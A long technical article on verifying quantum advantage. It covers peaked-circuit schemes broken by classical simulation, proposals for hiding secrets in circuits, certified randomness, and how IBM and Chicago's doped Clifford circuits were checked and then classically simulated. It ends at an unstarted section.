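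BlueQubit had already tried this attack on its own circuits, and it failed because of the hidden swaps. Swapping two neighbouring qubits is easy to describe, but it raises the size of the link between them from 1 to 4, because what enters on one side now leaves on the other. If ten qubits in the left half of the chain swap places with ten in the right half, the middle link needs a size of 4¹⁰, or about a million, which makes the chain unmanageable even though only the order of the qubits has changed.

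Kremer and Dupuis added a step they call unswapping, which removes the swaps. When the chain has more than a million entries, the program stops absorbing gates and goes to the largest link. It tries exchanging the two qubits there on the input side of the chain, on the output side and on both. If any of these exchanges shrinks the link, the program keeps and records the best one, then rechecks the neighbouring links, which may now shrink too. When no exchange shrinks a link any further, it relabels the qubits in the rest of the circuit to match and goes back to absorbing gates. After the last gate, it applies the chain to the all-0 state and draws samples.

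The program doesn't need to know where BlueQubit put the swaps. It made slow progress through roughly the first 300 two-qubit operations, but after about 700, each round of unswapping reduced the chain almost to nothing. About 110 of its 1,000 samples were the peak string, close to the 10% BlueQubit had designed for. The classical simulation was faster than H2, and its samples were correct about 13 times as often. The 3.2-million-year extrapolation was too high by a factor of billions.

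BlueQubit and IBM had meanwhile run related circuits on an IBM processor, with a similar outcome. In December 2025, according to IBM, the processor found the peak of a 5,000-gate circuit in under 12 minutes, while BlueQubit's classical methods would have taken an estimated four months. By February, new classical methods were faster than the quantum processors, taking between a few seconds and an hour. For a 49-qubit circuit with 4,020 gates, the Quantum Advantage Tracker lists 633 seconds on the quantum processor plus 197 seconds of classical processing, against 38 seconds on a single GPU.

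Kremer and Dupuis blame the way the circuits are built rather than how well they are disguised. The peak exists because the two halves of the circuit cancel, and the same cancellation makes the circuit easy to simulate. More elaborate swaps might slow the attack enough for a quantum computer to finish first, but they wouldn't remove the weakness. The attack would stall on a random circuit with no mirror structure. It also doesn't contradict a proof by Gharibyan and colleagues that recognizing a peaked circuit can be hard even for a quantum computer when both the input and the output are secret. But that proof concerns the hardest possible circuits, and BlueQubit's had a known input and a particular structure.

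A correct secret string is better evidence for an outsider than any fidelity estimate. The main difficulty with the strict view is that the verifier has to build the circuit around the secret and then give that circuit to someone who might cheat by recovering the secret classically. Factoring has the same form, since the verifier can make the number by multiplying two secret primes. But decades of work have produced no efficient classical way to recover the primes, whereas BlueQubit's circuits were broken classically after a few months.

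### Newer ways to hide the answer

Kremer and Dupuis suggest that a peak would be harder to break if it came from a hard problem instead of a disguised cancellation. One of their examples is Hidden Code Sampling, which Deshpande, Fefferman, Hangleiter and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Peaked quantum advantage using error correction*.

Measuring the qubits of an error-correcting code gives "syndrome" bits, which reveal where errors occurred, and "logical" bits, which carry the information. In the proposal, Bob has the quantum computer and Alice is the verifier. Bob prepares a standard state of the code, rotates every qubit by the same angle, as if a small error had hit all of them, and measures. The measurement can produce many different bit strings, but for almost any set of syndrome bits, only one set of logical bits is likely. Alice tells Bob enough about the code to run the circuit but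 keeps secret the part needed to work out which logical bits go with which syndrome. She uses that part to check each string quickly.

Bob can cheat by replacing the rotations with random errors. This turns the circuit into an easily simulated Clifford circuit, and the logical bits still match the syndromes. But the syndromes then appear with the wrong frequencies, so Alice runs a second test on their frequencies. This test requires a partial simulation of the circuit, which in the paper's main example takes on the order of 2^(*n*/3) steps for *n* qubits, compared with 2^(*n*/2) for a full simulation. For 120 qubits, that is about 10¹² steps instead of 10¹⁸, so Alice could check a computation that would take about a million times as many steps to simulate.

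Faster simulators of the same type would also speed up Alice's check, so they would not close the gap. This is an improvement on cross-entropy benchmarking, which has no such gap. But the computation Alice's check requires still grows exponentially, and her second test catches only the cheating strategies she compares the samples against. Deshpande and colleagues conjecture that no efficient classical method can pass both tests, but have not proved it.

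Yan (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Advantage via Clifford Obfuscation*, starts from a random Clifford circuit, which is the verifier's key. A program replaces small overlapping patches of the circuit with equivalent ones with different gate angles, until the circuit looks random. The verifier can still calculate the ideal probabilities from the original circuit and use them to score the samples. To make the circuit harder, Yan also lets the patches differ slightly from the originals, which lowers the score in proportion to the loss of fidelity.

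In tests on circuits of about 12 qubits, the angles looked nearly uniform and a standard simplification program barely simplified the circuits. This is weak evidence, and Yan partly acknowledges that by noting that subtler correlations between the angles might remain. BlueQubit's circuits had also withstood a standard simplification program and their designers' own attacks.

Cryptographers usually try to end such cycles of proposal and attack by proving that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a well-studied problem. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a test inspired by peaked circuits. The test uses quantum indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling circuits so that no efficient program can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that do the same thing.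 The verifier secretly chooses between a circuit that flips a qubit and one that leaves it alone, then scrambles the chosen circuit and sends it off. A quantum computer can run the circuit and read the qubit. A cheater has to guess, so the verifier repeats the test until passing by luck is very unlikely.

The proof that cheating is hard starts with any yes-or-no problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently and a classical one can't. A quantum circuit can solve the problem, flip a qubit if the answer is yes, and then undo the rest of its work. Overall, this circuit either flips the qubit or does nothing, so once scrambled it looks the same as one of the verifier's circuits. A classical program that could efficiently tell which of the two a scrambled circuit does could therefore solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

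The test's security therefore depends almost entirely on the scrambling, and nobody has yet constructed a scrambling method from standard cryptographic assumptions. Gheorghiu and colleagues identify what a secure test would need and outline a possible approach, but they do not supply a working version or a circuit that experimenters could run.

### Certified randomness

One application already works with an untrusted server, though checking the output takes a lot of computation. A lottery may need random numbers and evidence that the supplier generated them on request rather than reading them from a prepared list. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Acharya and Alexeev, 2025), a client used a small random seed to generate challenge circuits and sent them over the internet to Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1. The server had to return samples quickly, and the client scored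 them later.

The scheme depends on the deadline because a classical server would not have time to simulate the circuits. A high score therefore suggests that the strings came from quantum measurements, whose results nobody can predict. The client can take much longer to score the strings, but it needed supercomputers to do so because these are ordinary random circuits with no planted secret.

The circuits therefore have to be too hard to simulate before the deadline but easy enough to simulate eventually. Such circuits can certify random numbers, provided the client has not underestimated the server's classical computing power, but they can't show that a computation is beyond classical computers altogether. With a planted secret that survived attack, checking would take little computation, and Hangleiter sees certified randomness as a likely first use for such a secret.

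### A memory advantage without conjectures

Every scheme described so far assumes that some task is hard for classical computers. *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources* (Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by comparing memory instead of speed. In its task, Alice receives a description of a random 12-qubit state and Bob receives a randomly chosen measurement. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his measurement. Bob must then name strings that his measurement of the state would be likely to produce. In the experiment, Alice and Bob were the same machine at two different times, so the message was whatever the machine stored in between.

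Quantinuum's H1-1 stored the state in 12 qubits. A classical machine would have to store useful information about the state's 4,096 amplitudes without knowing which measurement was coming. The team proved a lower limit on the number of bits this takes for any XEB score. Over 10,000 trials, H1-1 averaged 0.427, with a standard error of 0.013. Matching that average takes at least 78 classical bits, or 62 if the true score was five standard errors lower. The team also found a classical method that reaches 0.427 with 330 bits. Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim First ‘Unconditional Proof’ of Quantum Advantage. What Happens Next?* reports that classical computers "needed 330 bits", but the team proved only that matching H1-1's average takes at least 78.

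The lower limit is a theorem, so no future algorithm can overturn it. This makes the result more permanent than any of the sampling claims, but it doesn't concern speed. A laptop has far more than a few hundred bits of memory and can simulate 12 qubits almost instantly. Fefferman, who was not involved, told Gizmodo that the experiment was "proving something completely different from past experiments" and linked its lack of assumptions to a "moving of the goalposts".

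The experiment also fails the untrusted-server test, because a server with 330 bits of ordinary memory could earn the same score. An outsider has to trust that the machine stored only 12 qubits and did not use other parts of the hardware as extra memory. Kretschmer and colleagues acknowledge another loophole. They generated Bob's random measurement before the machine prepared Alice's state, so in principle the machine could have had access to it. A larger experiment would make hidden memory a less plausible explanation. With 26 qubits, a classical machine would need at least 1.1 million bits of memory to earn a near-perfect score, but a quantum machine would need much more accurate gates to reach that score.

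## Did the fidelity bound hold?

Hangleiter judges an advantage claim first by whether the experiment solved its task correctly, then by how hard the task is for classical computers. For IBM and Chicago, the first question is whether the processor ran as faithfully as their lower bound implied. In July, no one outside the team could check this because the ideal output probabilities hadn't been published. Classical simulations have since supplied them for both the line and the ring, and the hardware samples scored about as well as the bound predicts. This is good evidence that the bound held, although the scores are too imprecise to rule out a small error in the bound.

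### The team's own tests

The argument for the bound applies to any number of phase-shifting gates, as long as they sit where the checks allow. Martiel and colleagues could therefore test the bound on versions of the ring circuit that were easier to measure. In each version, the fidelity should be at most about 0.01 lower than in the plain Clifford circuit. The team ran the tests in two sessions. The second covered more circuits but used half as many stabilizers for most of them, so its results are less precise.

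| Gates inserted | Method | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct fidelity estimation | 0.38(1) | 0.38(2) |
| 5 T | Direct fidelity estimation | – | 0.42(2) |
| 5 S | Direct fidelity estimation | – | 0.39(2) |
| 75 T | XEB | – | 0.38(4) |
| 75 S | Direct fidelity estimation | – | 0.42(2) |
| 314 S | Direct fidelity estimation | 0.38(1) | 0.40(2) |
| 314 Z | Direct fidelity estimation | 0.38(1) | – |
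| 314 T | Bound only | at least 0.349 | at least 0.335 |

The test with S gates was the most informative. An S gate shifts the phase by a quarter turn, twice as far as a T gate, and the control software produces both in the same way. But the S gate is a Clifford gate, so the team could fill all 314 positions with S gates and still measure the fidelity directly. It stayed at 0.38. Unlike the acceptance rate, this test would also have revealed accidental Z errors at the inserted gates. A Z error rate above about 2 in 10,000 per phase shift would have lowered the fidelity by more than two standard errors.

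Inserting S gates also changes which errors are harmless. If the hardware had been especially prone to errors that leave the original Clifford state unchanged, many of them would have damaged the new state, and the fidelity would have dropped. The Z gates served as a control because they only reverse the signs of some stabilizers. The fidelity should therefore have stayed the same, and it did.

Only the test with 5 T gates directly measures the fidelity of a circuit containing real T gates. It took 35 million runs and just over two hours. The measured fidelity was 0.42, slightly higher than without T gates, but the difference is within the statistical error. Five gates are too few to reveal small faults, because each gate would have to fail about 3% of the time to produce a noticeable drop.

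For 75 T gates, the team switched to XEB and calculated the probabilities of 1,197 strings, which took an average of 15 hours each on 56 processor threads. The test used about a quarter as many T gates as the hard circuit, but its standard error is 0.04.

The team also compared how often each pattern of results from the 12 checks appeared, including in the runs it discarded. This comparison is much more detailed than the acceptance rate, which counts only one of the 4,096 possible patterns. The patterns appeared with nearly the same frequencies in every circuit, which supports the assumption that the noise did not change from one circuit to another.

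These tests could have exposed a serious mistake, but they did not. However, none of them scored a circuit with 314 T gates, and the team ran them all itself.

### Scores from the hard circuits

Manabe and colleagues scored the line circuit in August, using the exact probabilities they had calculated for all 2,051 published strings. They used a logarithmic version of XEB:

log-XEB = γ + mean of ln(2ⁿ*p*)

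Here *p* is the ideal probability of an observed string and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. As with ordinary XEB, uniform guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect machine scores 1, but the logarithm reduces the influence of a few very likely strings. The line's samples scored 0.350, with a 95% interval from 0.298 to 0.403, entirely above the bound of 0.284. The score is only about one standard error above 0.32, the fidelity the team had measured for the Clifford version.

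In September, K. Renaud posted the calculated probabilities for the ring on the Quantum Advantage Tracker. Qiu and colleagues used them to compute an ordinary XEB of 0.390 for the 1,389 hardware samples, with a standard error of 0.034. This is above the bound of 0.349, but the 95% interval, about 0.32 to 0.46, includes values below the bound. The score does rule out a gross failure, since pure noise would have scored about 0, more than 11 standard errors lower.

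Manabe, Gu and Pan later co-authored the IBM and Chicago paper, but this does little to weaken the check on the fidelity bound, because anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the calculation from the published circuit and bitstrings. Renaud and Qiu's group did not co-author the paper.

IBM had criticized earlier experiments for inferring the quality of their hardest circuits from XEB scores on simpler ones, calling this a "proxy of a proxy". The new scores come from the hard circuits' own samples, which avoids half of that criticism, but they are still a proxy for fidelity. Manabe and colleagues accordingly call their result "numerically compatible" with the bound, while Martiel and colleagues go further, writing that the simulation "independently verified" the estimated fidelity.

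### Why the scores are not proof

XEB equals fidelity only if the ideal output probabilities follow the Porter-Thomas distribution and errors turn the output into uniform noise. Good evidence supports the first condition on the ring. Qiu and colleagues scored their own classical samples, drawn from a nearly ideal distribution, and got 1.009 ± 0.038, consistent with the value of 1 expected under Porter-Thomas.

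The second condition is harder to establish. XEB uses only the probabilities of the output strings, but fidelity depends on the full quantum state. A phase error just before measurement lowers the fidelity but leaves every string's probability unchanged, so XEB can't detect it.

XEB and fidelity differed in an earlier IBM experiment, which used an undoped circuit with 70 qubits and no T gates. The circuit is meant to be hard because the team measures the qubits in a non-Clifford basis. Qiu and colleagues found that the probabilities of its samples looked like a mixture of ideal and uniformly random output, as the noise condition requires. But its XEB was 0.466 ± 0.031, while the measured fidelity was 0.37 ± 0.02, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors.

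Readout errors probably explain part of the gap between XEB and the measured fidelity. In direct fidelity estimation, misreading one of the qubits involved turns a +1 into a −1, a loss of two points. In XEB, a misread bit typically makes a good string effectively random, which lowers its expected score by only one point, from 1 to 0. A typical stabilizer leaves out about a quarter of the qubits, which offsets some of the difference, but XEB still tends to come out higher than the measured fidelity.

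For the ring, the published readout figures allow a rough correction:

- The 64 data qubits had an average readout error of 0.43%, so the chance of reading all of them correctly was about 76%. Dividing 0.390 by 0.76 gives about 0.51 for the fidelity before readout.
- Readout errors had lowered the directly measured fidelity of the Clifford version from an estimated 0.55 to 0.38, a factor of 0.69. Multiplying 0.51 by this factor gives about 0.35.

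The second figure is the fairer comparison with the bound, because the team derived the bound from a fidelity that also included readout errors. Most of the apparent margin between 0.390 and 0.349 disappears, and the remaining difference is far smaller than the statistical error of about 0.03. The same correction lowers the score for 75 T gates from 0.38 to about 0.33, compared with that session's bound of 0.335. However, the bound looks conservative for the state before readout, since both XEB and direct fidelity estimation suggest a fidelity above 0.5.

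The agreement is persuasive mainly because the two methods have different weaknesses. The bound relies on measurements of a Clifford circuit and an argument about how T gates affect errors, while XEB relies on the hard circuit's output strings and an assumption about how errors change them. A mistake in the bound would go unnoticed only if XEB had a similar mistake on both of the circuits used for the comparison.

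### Noise that does not fit the model

The theorem already allows for correlated Pauli errors. Systematic errors are a more serious concern. Martiel and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem that subtracts a term for the interference these errors cause. The figure of 0.349 omits this term because twirling is supposed to remove the interference.

The team twirled each circuit using only 50 random versions, and so few runs passed the checks that, for at least one stabilizer, 14 of the 50 versions contributed no data. The team's evidence that any leftover interference did little harm comes from simulations of only 16 qubits.

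The ring's XEB score is better evidence because it comes from the full-size experiment. If interference had lowered the fidelity by 0.1, the expected score would have been about 0.31 after allowing for readout errors. The measured score is more than two standard errors above that. A loss of 0.02 or 0.03 could still have gone unnoticed, and would matter for a bound stated to three decimal places.

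### Whether the T gates were noiseless

The team's formal argument that T gates add no noise assumes that any errors they cause would be X, Y and Z in equal proportions. The checks would then detect two-thirds of the errors at any T gate they cover, and the acceptance rate would fall. The checks would miss errors consisting only of Z. The measurement with 314 S gates is the team's best answer to that objection, because it covers every position.

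The outside score is a further test, with all 314 T gates present. The team had removed T gates that affect only the final phases, so a Z error at one of the remaining gates would generally change the output strings. If each gate caused such an error once in a thousand times, about 27% of runs would contain at least one, and the expected XEB would fall from about 0.42 to 0.30. The measured XEB was 0.390, so even that error rate is unlikely.

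### What an outsider can conclude

The bound is device-dependent, so it cannot prove to an outsider that a quantum computer produced the strings. XEB cannot prove this either, because Qiu's classical samples for the ring, generated on GPUs, scored 1.009, higher than the quantum computer's samples.

The ring's bound may be hard to audit, even for people who trust the experimenters. Martiel and colleagues say their data and circuits are public, but Qiu and colleagues report that the ring's check circuit is not public and that they could not reconstruct it. Without it, outsiders cannot repeat the simulation that put the possible loss of fidelity at 0.010. The line's full circuit, including its 27 check qubits, is public.

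PostQuantum warns that the line's 0.284 is not the share of runs that were correct, and the same is true of the ring's 0.349. A single string usually cannot be right or wrong, because the ideal circuit can produce a vast number of different strings. If the noise condition behind XEB holds, the ring's samples resemble a list in which 39% come from the ideal circuit and the rest are random, but nobody can tell which are which.

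The 95% confidence attached to the bound covers only statistical error in the measurements and simulations, not whether the assumptions about noise are correct. The outside scores make those assumptions more believable for the line and the ring, but such checks are possible only when a classical computer can calculate the probabilities. The third circuit, from November, has a bound of 0.162 that still lacks a comparable outside check.

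## Was the computation beyond classical computers?

Outsiders could score IBM's samples only because classical computers had calculated the ideal probabilities, a calculation IBM and Chicago had expected to be infeasible. By late November, other groups had simulated the line circuit, the ring circuit and the older undoped circuit. A third doped circuit has not yet been simulated.

The case that the computation was hard for classical computers rested on proofs about how the difficulty grows as circuits get larger, and on estimates of the computing resources a classical computer would need for the circuit IBM ran.

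### What the proofs cover

Martiel and colleagues prove that the hardest circuits of their general type can carry out any quantum computation. The proof assumes that a phase rotation of any angle can be added to any qubit in any layer. With every angle set to zero, the repeating pattern of Hadamard and controlled-Z gates eventually undoes itself. Adding one rotation at the right point produces either a rotation of a single qubit or a gate that entangles two neighbours, and combinations of these can build any quantum circuit. Calculating the output probabilities is therefore #P-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

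Almost every circuit of this type could still be easy. To argue against that, the team adapted the method that Fefferman and others at Berkeley had used for random circuits. The proof starts with a hard circuit and adds a random amount to every angle, which turns it into a typical random circuit. Shrinking the random amounts to zero recovers the hard circuit. As they shrink, the probability of any given output string closely follows a polynomial. If a classical algorithm gave the right probability for eight out of nine random circuits, someone could run it on many circuits close to the random one, correct the errors and extend the polynomial to the hard circuit. Calculating the probabilities of typical circuits is therefore #P-hard too.

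This result applies only to extremely precise probabilities, whereas the quantum computer just draws samples. To show that sampling is hard, the team needs two conjectures:

- The probabilities are still #P-hard to calculate with an error of 2⁻ⁿ divided by some power of *n*. An average string has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so this error is a modest fraction of a typical value. Nobody has proved hardness for errors that large.
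- The polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of ever harder classes of problems, has infinitely many distinct levels. Most computer scientists believe this.

The conjecture about errors is also unproven for ordinary random circuit sampling, so doped Clifford sampling has roughly the same theoretical support as Google's task. But the proof assumes a random angle at every position, while the ring circuit has T gates at about one position in 15, all with the same angle. The proof also concerns samplers whose output is close to ideal, and the output of IBM's hardware was some way from ideal.

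The proofs would not give a running time for 64 qubits even if they matched the experiment exactly. A method whose memory use doubles with every two extra qubits is exponential, but at 70 qubits it may need to store only 2³⁵ numbers, which fit on two large GPUs. Conversely, some classical algorithms can sample from noisy random circuits in polynomial time, but at low error rates the polynomial's degree is so high that they are useless in practice.

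### The estimates for one circuit

For the ring, Martiel and colleagues tested the main classical methods and found them all impractical. The best order a standard search program found for contracting the circuit's tensor network would produce arrays of up to 2⁷¹ entries, or about 19 billion terabytes. Limiting the arrays to roughly the memory of one GPU increased the computation further.

Another method stores the state as a chain of arrays and trims the links between them. Trimming works well when a few terms in each link hold most of the total weight. In a Clifford state all the terms have equal weight, so keeping a fidelity of 0.38 means keeping at least 38% of them. The middle link of a fully entangled 64-qubit state has 2³² terms, 38% of which is about 1.6 billion. T gates make the weights less equal, but in the team's tests this did not help enough.

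Stabilizer methods handle entanglement well but slow down sharply as T gates are added. In tests with up to 70 T gates, the running time of the best program doubled with about every three additional T gates. At that rate, 314 T gates would take about 10²⁴ times as long as 70. A hybrid method needed almost no extra computation for the first 64 T gates, but the computation it needed then grew even faster. Replacing T gates with Clifford gates saved very little computation, because the fidelity fell below the hardware's after about five replacements.

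The team also tried a simulation method that exploits noise. Matching the hardware would require simulating an error rate of about 0.04% per gate, but the study that introduced the method had gone no lower than 6%. When the team ran the method on the ring, it reached its memory limit after four of the 73 layers.

These tests are good evidence against the programs the team tried, but they do not establish a minimum number of operations for other programs. The team came closest to a minimum by searching through 100 million ways of dividing the qubits into two groups. The least entangled division had 27 bits of entanglement, so the team concluded that a simulator using it would need at least 2²⁷ (about 134 million) operations, which a laptop can do in under a second.

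### Simulating the line sideways

The same kind of search had already given a misleading answer for the line circuit. A direct simulation moves forward in time and must store the state of all 70 qubits. Manabe and colleagues instead moved along the line of qubits, processing each qubit's whole history before going on to the next.

This works because a controlled-Z gate is a sum of two terms, one in which the first qubit is 0 and its neighbour is unchanged, and one in which the first qubit is 1 and its neighbour undergoes a Z. The first qubit therefore affects the second only through a list of 0s and 1s, one for each gate between them. Neighbours interact in every other layer, so over 70 layers the list has 35 entries.

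The simulation starts with an array of 2³⁵ numbers, one for each possible list. It works through the gates on the second qubit and replaces the array with a new array for the lists between the second and third qubits. It continues like this to the end of the row, where the single remaining number is the amplitude of the chosen output string.

Single-qubit gates, including T gates, change the numbers in the array but not its size, so the calculation would have been just as large with no T gates or with ten times as many. The array doubles in size with every two extra layers. A 60-layer version fits on a single 16-gigabyte gaming graphics card.

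At 70 layers, the largest array has 2³⁵ entries and takes up 256 GiB, which the team spread over eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. A separate algorithm proved that no contraction order for this network needs fewer entries. IBM's general-purpose search program had found an order that needed 2⁴³ entries, 256 times as many, although the two teams may have counted slightly differently. The program had missed a regular pattern in the shape of the circuit.

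The team ran 32 groups of eight GPUs in parallel. After a slower start, each contraction took about 32 seconds and gave the amplitudes of 256 strings, including one from IBM's list. Contractions for all 2,051 listed strings took 37.3 minutes on the 256 GPUs, or about 159 GPU-hours.

Sweeping sideways through a tensor network was a known technique, and it required no new hardware, since researchers had already used up to 1,024 H100s for similar contractions. The line circuit was therefore never beyond the practical reach of classical computers, although nobody had published a simulation of it using this technique when IBM made its announcement.

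### The difference between probabilities and samples

The 37.3-minute computation produced probabilities, not new samples. Computer scientists call calculating probabilities strong simulation and drawing samples weak simulation, as Koch (2026) explains in *Classical Clifford+T Sampling without Computing Marginals*. Using probabilities to draw samples takes extra work, because nobody can list the probabilities of all 2⁷⁰ strings and pick from the list.

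A program can draw samples by choosing a string at random, calculating its probability and keeping the string with a chance proportional to that probability. For random circuits this takes about ten calculations per sample. Batching takes only one contraction per sample. The program chooses all but the last few bits at random, calculates the amplitude of every possible ending and picks an ending according to their probabilities. The samples are slightly off because the program treats all beginnings as equally likely. With eight bits left open, as in the line simulation, the probability of any event is wrong by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

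For stabilizer methods, the usual conversion takes much more computation. It chooses the bits one by one, and the calculation for each bit involves a circuit with twice as many T gates, which squares a running time that is already exponential in the number of T gates. Koch describes a way to avoid this by starting with a sample from a circuit without T gates and adding the gates back one at a time. It needs only two probability calculations per T gate, or 628 for the ring. But the last of these still involve nearly all 314 T gates, so the method doesn't make the ring feasible to simulate.

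Manabe and colleagues used batching to estimate how long a classical computer would need for the quantum computer's actual task. A classical computer can match 2,051 samples of fidelity 0.284 by drawing 583 good samples and adding 1,468 random strings. On the same 256 GPUs, this would take about 10.6 minutes, compared with 16.1 minutes for the quantum computer. By the same arithmetic, matching the 0.35 that IBM's samples scored would take about 13 minutes. The team did not run this calculation, but it had already timed 2,051 contractions of exactly this kind, so the projection is much more reliable than the extrapolations in earlier disputes over quantum advantage.

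### Closing the line into a ring

The sideways sweep starts at the end of the row, where the first qubit has a neighbour on only one side. A ring has no end, so wherever the sweep starts, the array must track the gates on both sides of the part already covered. For the 64-qubit ring, the largest array would have 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 150 million terabytes, which is as much memory as storing the full quantum state would take.

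A simulator could also cut the ring open by fixing the terms for every gate between one pair of neighbouring qubits, then repeat the line calculation for each combination of terms. The ring has 73 layers, so there are about 2³⁶, or 70 billion, combinations. At 32 seconds each, they would take eight GPUs about 70,000 years.

Manabe and colleagues considered other ways to block their method. Adding layers would enlarge the array, and they estimated that 1,024 H100s could handle only about 86 layers, but deeper circuits accumulate more errors. More complicated two-qubit gates would raise the array for the line to 2⁶⁹ entries. However, most such gates are not Clifford gates, so the error checks would no longer work. Closing the ring blocked the sweep and kept both the controlled-Z gates and the checks.

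The IBM and Chicago team posted the ring on the tracker on 11 September. In a note in its revised paper, the team credits the line simulation and explains the change. The theoretical argument stayed the same. Manabe, Gu and Pan judged the ring to be out of reach, but only for the exact tensor network methods they had considered.

### The undoped circuit

At that point, classical methods had also not matched the quantum computer on the undoped circuit, which IBM's team had posted in April. The circuit's difficulty is supposed to come from the non-Clifford measurement basis. The quantum computer had produced 1,726 accepted samples in 1,950 seconds. IBM's team estimated that classical methods could take up to 10²⁵ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

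One reason for the high estimate was the circuit's very strong entanglement. Qiu and colleagues showed that this entanglement makes sampling easy. A pair of qubits with equal amplitudes on 00 and 11 is a small example. Measuring the first qubit gives a fair coin flip in any basis, and the result fixes the state of the second. The 70 qubits behave the same way when divided into two suitable groups of 35. One group always gives 35 fair coin flips, so an ordinary random number generator can supply them. Those results fix the other group's state, which has 2³⁵ amplitudes instead of the 2⁷⁰ for all 70 qubits.

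The program calculates that state, which takes up 256 GiB and fits on two H200 GPUs, and draws the other 35 bits from it. Suitable groups are easy to find. A random division of a random graph works about 29% of the time, and the team found one that worked within four tries.

Eight GPUs, working in pairs, produced 1,726 samples in 1,265 seconds, including startup and scoring every sample. Apart from rounding errors, the samples come from the ideal distribution. These samples and a second batch together had an XEB of 1.025 ± 0.024, compared with 0.466 for the hardware. On 2 November a tracker user called chayworks had posted another exact sampler for this circuit, a slower one that runs on ordinary processors.

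The memory this method needs still grows exponentially, reaching 8 TiB at 80 qubits and 256 TiB at 90. Qiu's team expects the method to become impractical for GPU clusters between those sizes, so a larger undoped circuit could still be hard to simulate.

### Exact probabilities for the ring

T gates inside a circuit rule out the coin-flip shortcut. But Renaud published exact probabilities for the ring's hardware samples on 22 September, only eleven days after the circuit appeared.

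Renaud's method, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, replaces each T gate with an extra qubit linked to the original one by a controlled-NOT gate. The T gate's effect enters only at the end, when the program combines the extra qubit's two possible values with fixed weights. This leaves a Clifford circuit on 378 qubits, made up of the 64 original qubits and 314 extra ones. A graph can represent this circuit's final state, with a point for each qubit and lines that record how the qubits are entangled.

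The amplitude of an output string is a sum over all 2³¹⁴ combinations of values for the extra qubits, but the program never lists them. It goes through the points one at a time and keeps a table of how the points already covered affect the rest. If three covered points connect to the same remaining points, only whether the sum of their values is odd or even matters, so the table tracks one bit instead of three. The table's size therefore depends on the number of *independent* connections between the covered points and the rest, which can be far smaller than the total number of connections.

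Renaud found an order in which the table never has to track more than 36 bits, partly because most of the T gates are near the end of the circuit. The largest table has 2³⁶ entries, compared with 2⁷¹ for the search program that IBM's team had used. The minimum may be lower than 36, since Qiu's team proved only that no order needs fewer than 10 bits.

Martiel and colleagues discussed this family of methods in their paper and pointed out that finding the best order is a hard problem in general. But a simulation needs only a good order, and Renaud found one.

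### New samples for the ring

Qiu and colleagues adapted Renaud's code to draw new samples. They split the calculation into four parts and updated the table in place, so that a 128 GiB table fits on a single GPU. Each pass fixes the first 44 bits at random, calculates the amplitudes of all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible endings and draws one ending. A pass takes 4.9 seconds, and each of the eight GPUs produced about 174 samples.

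This is the same batching method with 20 open bits instead of eight. The August paper's formula gives a resulting error in the distribution of about 0.00039. Qiu's team measured an average error of 0.00039 in the passes it checked.

Those checks were meant to give the classical samples a guarantee comparable to IBM's. Before the run, the team selected 64 of the 1,389 samples to audit. For each one, it recalculated all million amplitudes at higher numerical precision and compared them with those the sampler had used. The overlap fell short of perfect by an average of 0.00019, which suggests a fidelity of about 0.9996.

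The minimum guaranteed with 95% confidence is lower, at 0.908, because 64 audits can't rule out occasional failures. If 4.6% of all passes had produced useless output, there would still be a 5% chance that the audits missed every one of them. Even perfect results in all 64 audits could not have given a bound above 0.911.

The audits used the same graph and contraction code as the sampler, so they would not have revealed a mistake in translating the circuit into a graph. The team tested the program separately on 168 small circuits. Besides checking the quantum computer, the comparison with IBM's hardware samples checked the classical calculation, because the samples would have scored close to zero if the calculation had been for the wrong circuit.

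The slowest GPU finished after 864 seconds, compared with 870 seconds for the quantum computer. Qiu and colleagues treat the two times as equal because the GPU time excludes the wait for the machine and some of the start-up. It also excludes the audits, which took another 86 seconds per GPU but were not needed to produce the samples.

The near-tie in time understates the classical result because the classical samples were much more faithful than the quantum ones. To match the quantum computer's fidelity of 0.349, the GPUs would have needed only about 485 good samples, with random strings making up the rest. At 4.9 seconds per pass, that would have taken about five minutes.

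| Circuit | Classical work | Result | GPUs | Classical time | Quantum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Manabe and colleagues | Probabilities of 2,051 hardware samples | 256 | 37.3 minutes | 16.1 minutes |
| Line | Manabe and colleagues, projected | 2,051 new samples, fidelity 0.284 | 256 | 10.6 minutes | 16.1 minutes |
| Undoped | Qiu and colleagues | 1,726 new samples, ideal apart from rounding | 8 | 21.1 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
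| Ring | Qiu and colleagues | 1,389 new samples, fidelity at least 0.908 | 8 | 14.4 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

The ring also took much less GPU time to simulate than the line it replaced. Each new sample took about 5 seconds, while each contraction for the line had taken about 257. The methods and GPU models differed, so the 50-fold ratio is only a rough guide. Closing the ring blocked one simulation method, but another still worked and needed a single server instead of 32.

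### The third circuit

On 10 November, the IBM and Chicago team posted a revised circuit to address what it called "classical pressure". The new circuit again has 64 qubits, but 35 of its T gates are in the first half, where the ring had only one. The fidelity bound is lower, at 0.162.

The best order that Qiu and colleagues found for this circuit requires a table with 2⁶¹ entries, or about 18 million terabytes. Their program can handle about 2⁴⁰ entries. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a classical simulation of the circuit.

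Public testing has lasted less than a month, and the figure of 2⁶¹ comes from one team's search with one method. The estimate for the ring fell from 2⁷¹ to 2³⁶ when someone tried a different representation. Qiu's team suggests several next steps, including stabilizer methods for the early T gates. There are only 35 of these gates, well below the 75 or so that exact stabilizer programs can handle, but the later T gates would still have to be simulated. The lower fidelity also makes classical imitation easier, since only about one sample in six would have to be good.

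## Does built-in checking make a circuit easier to simulate?

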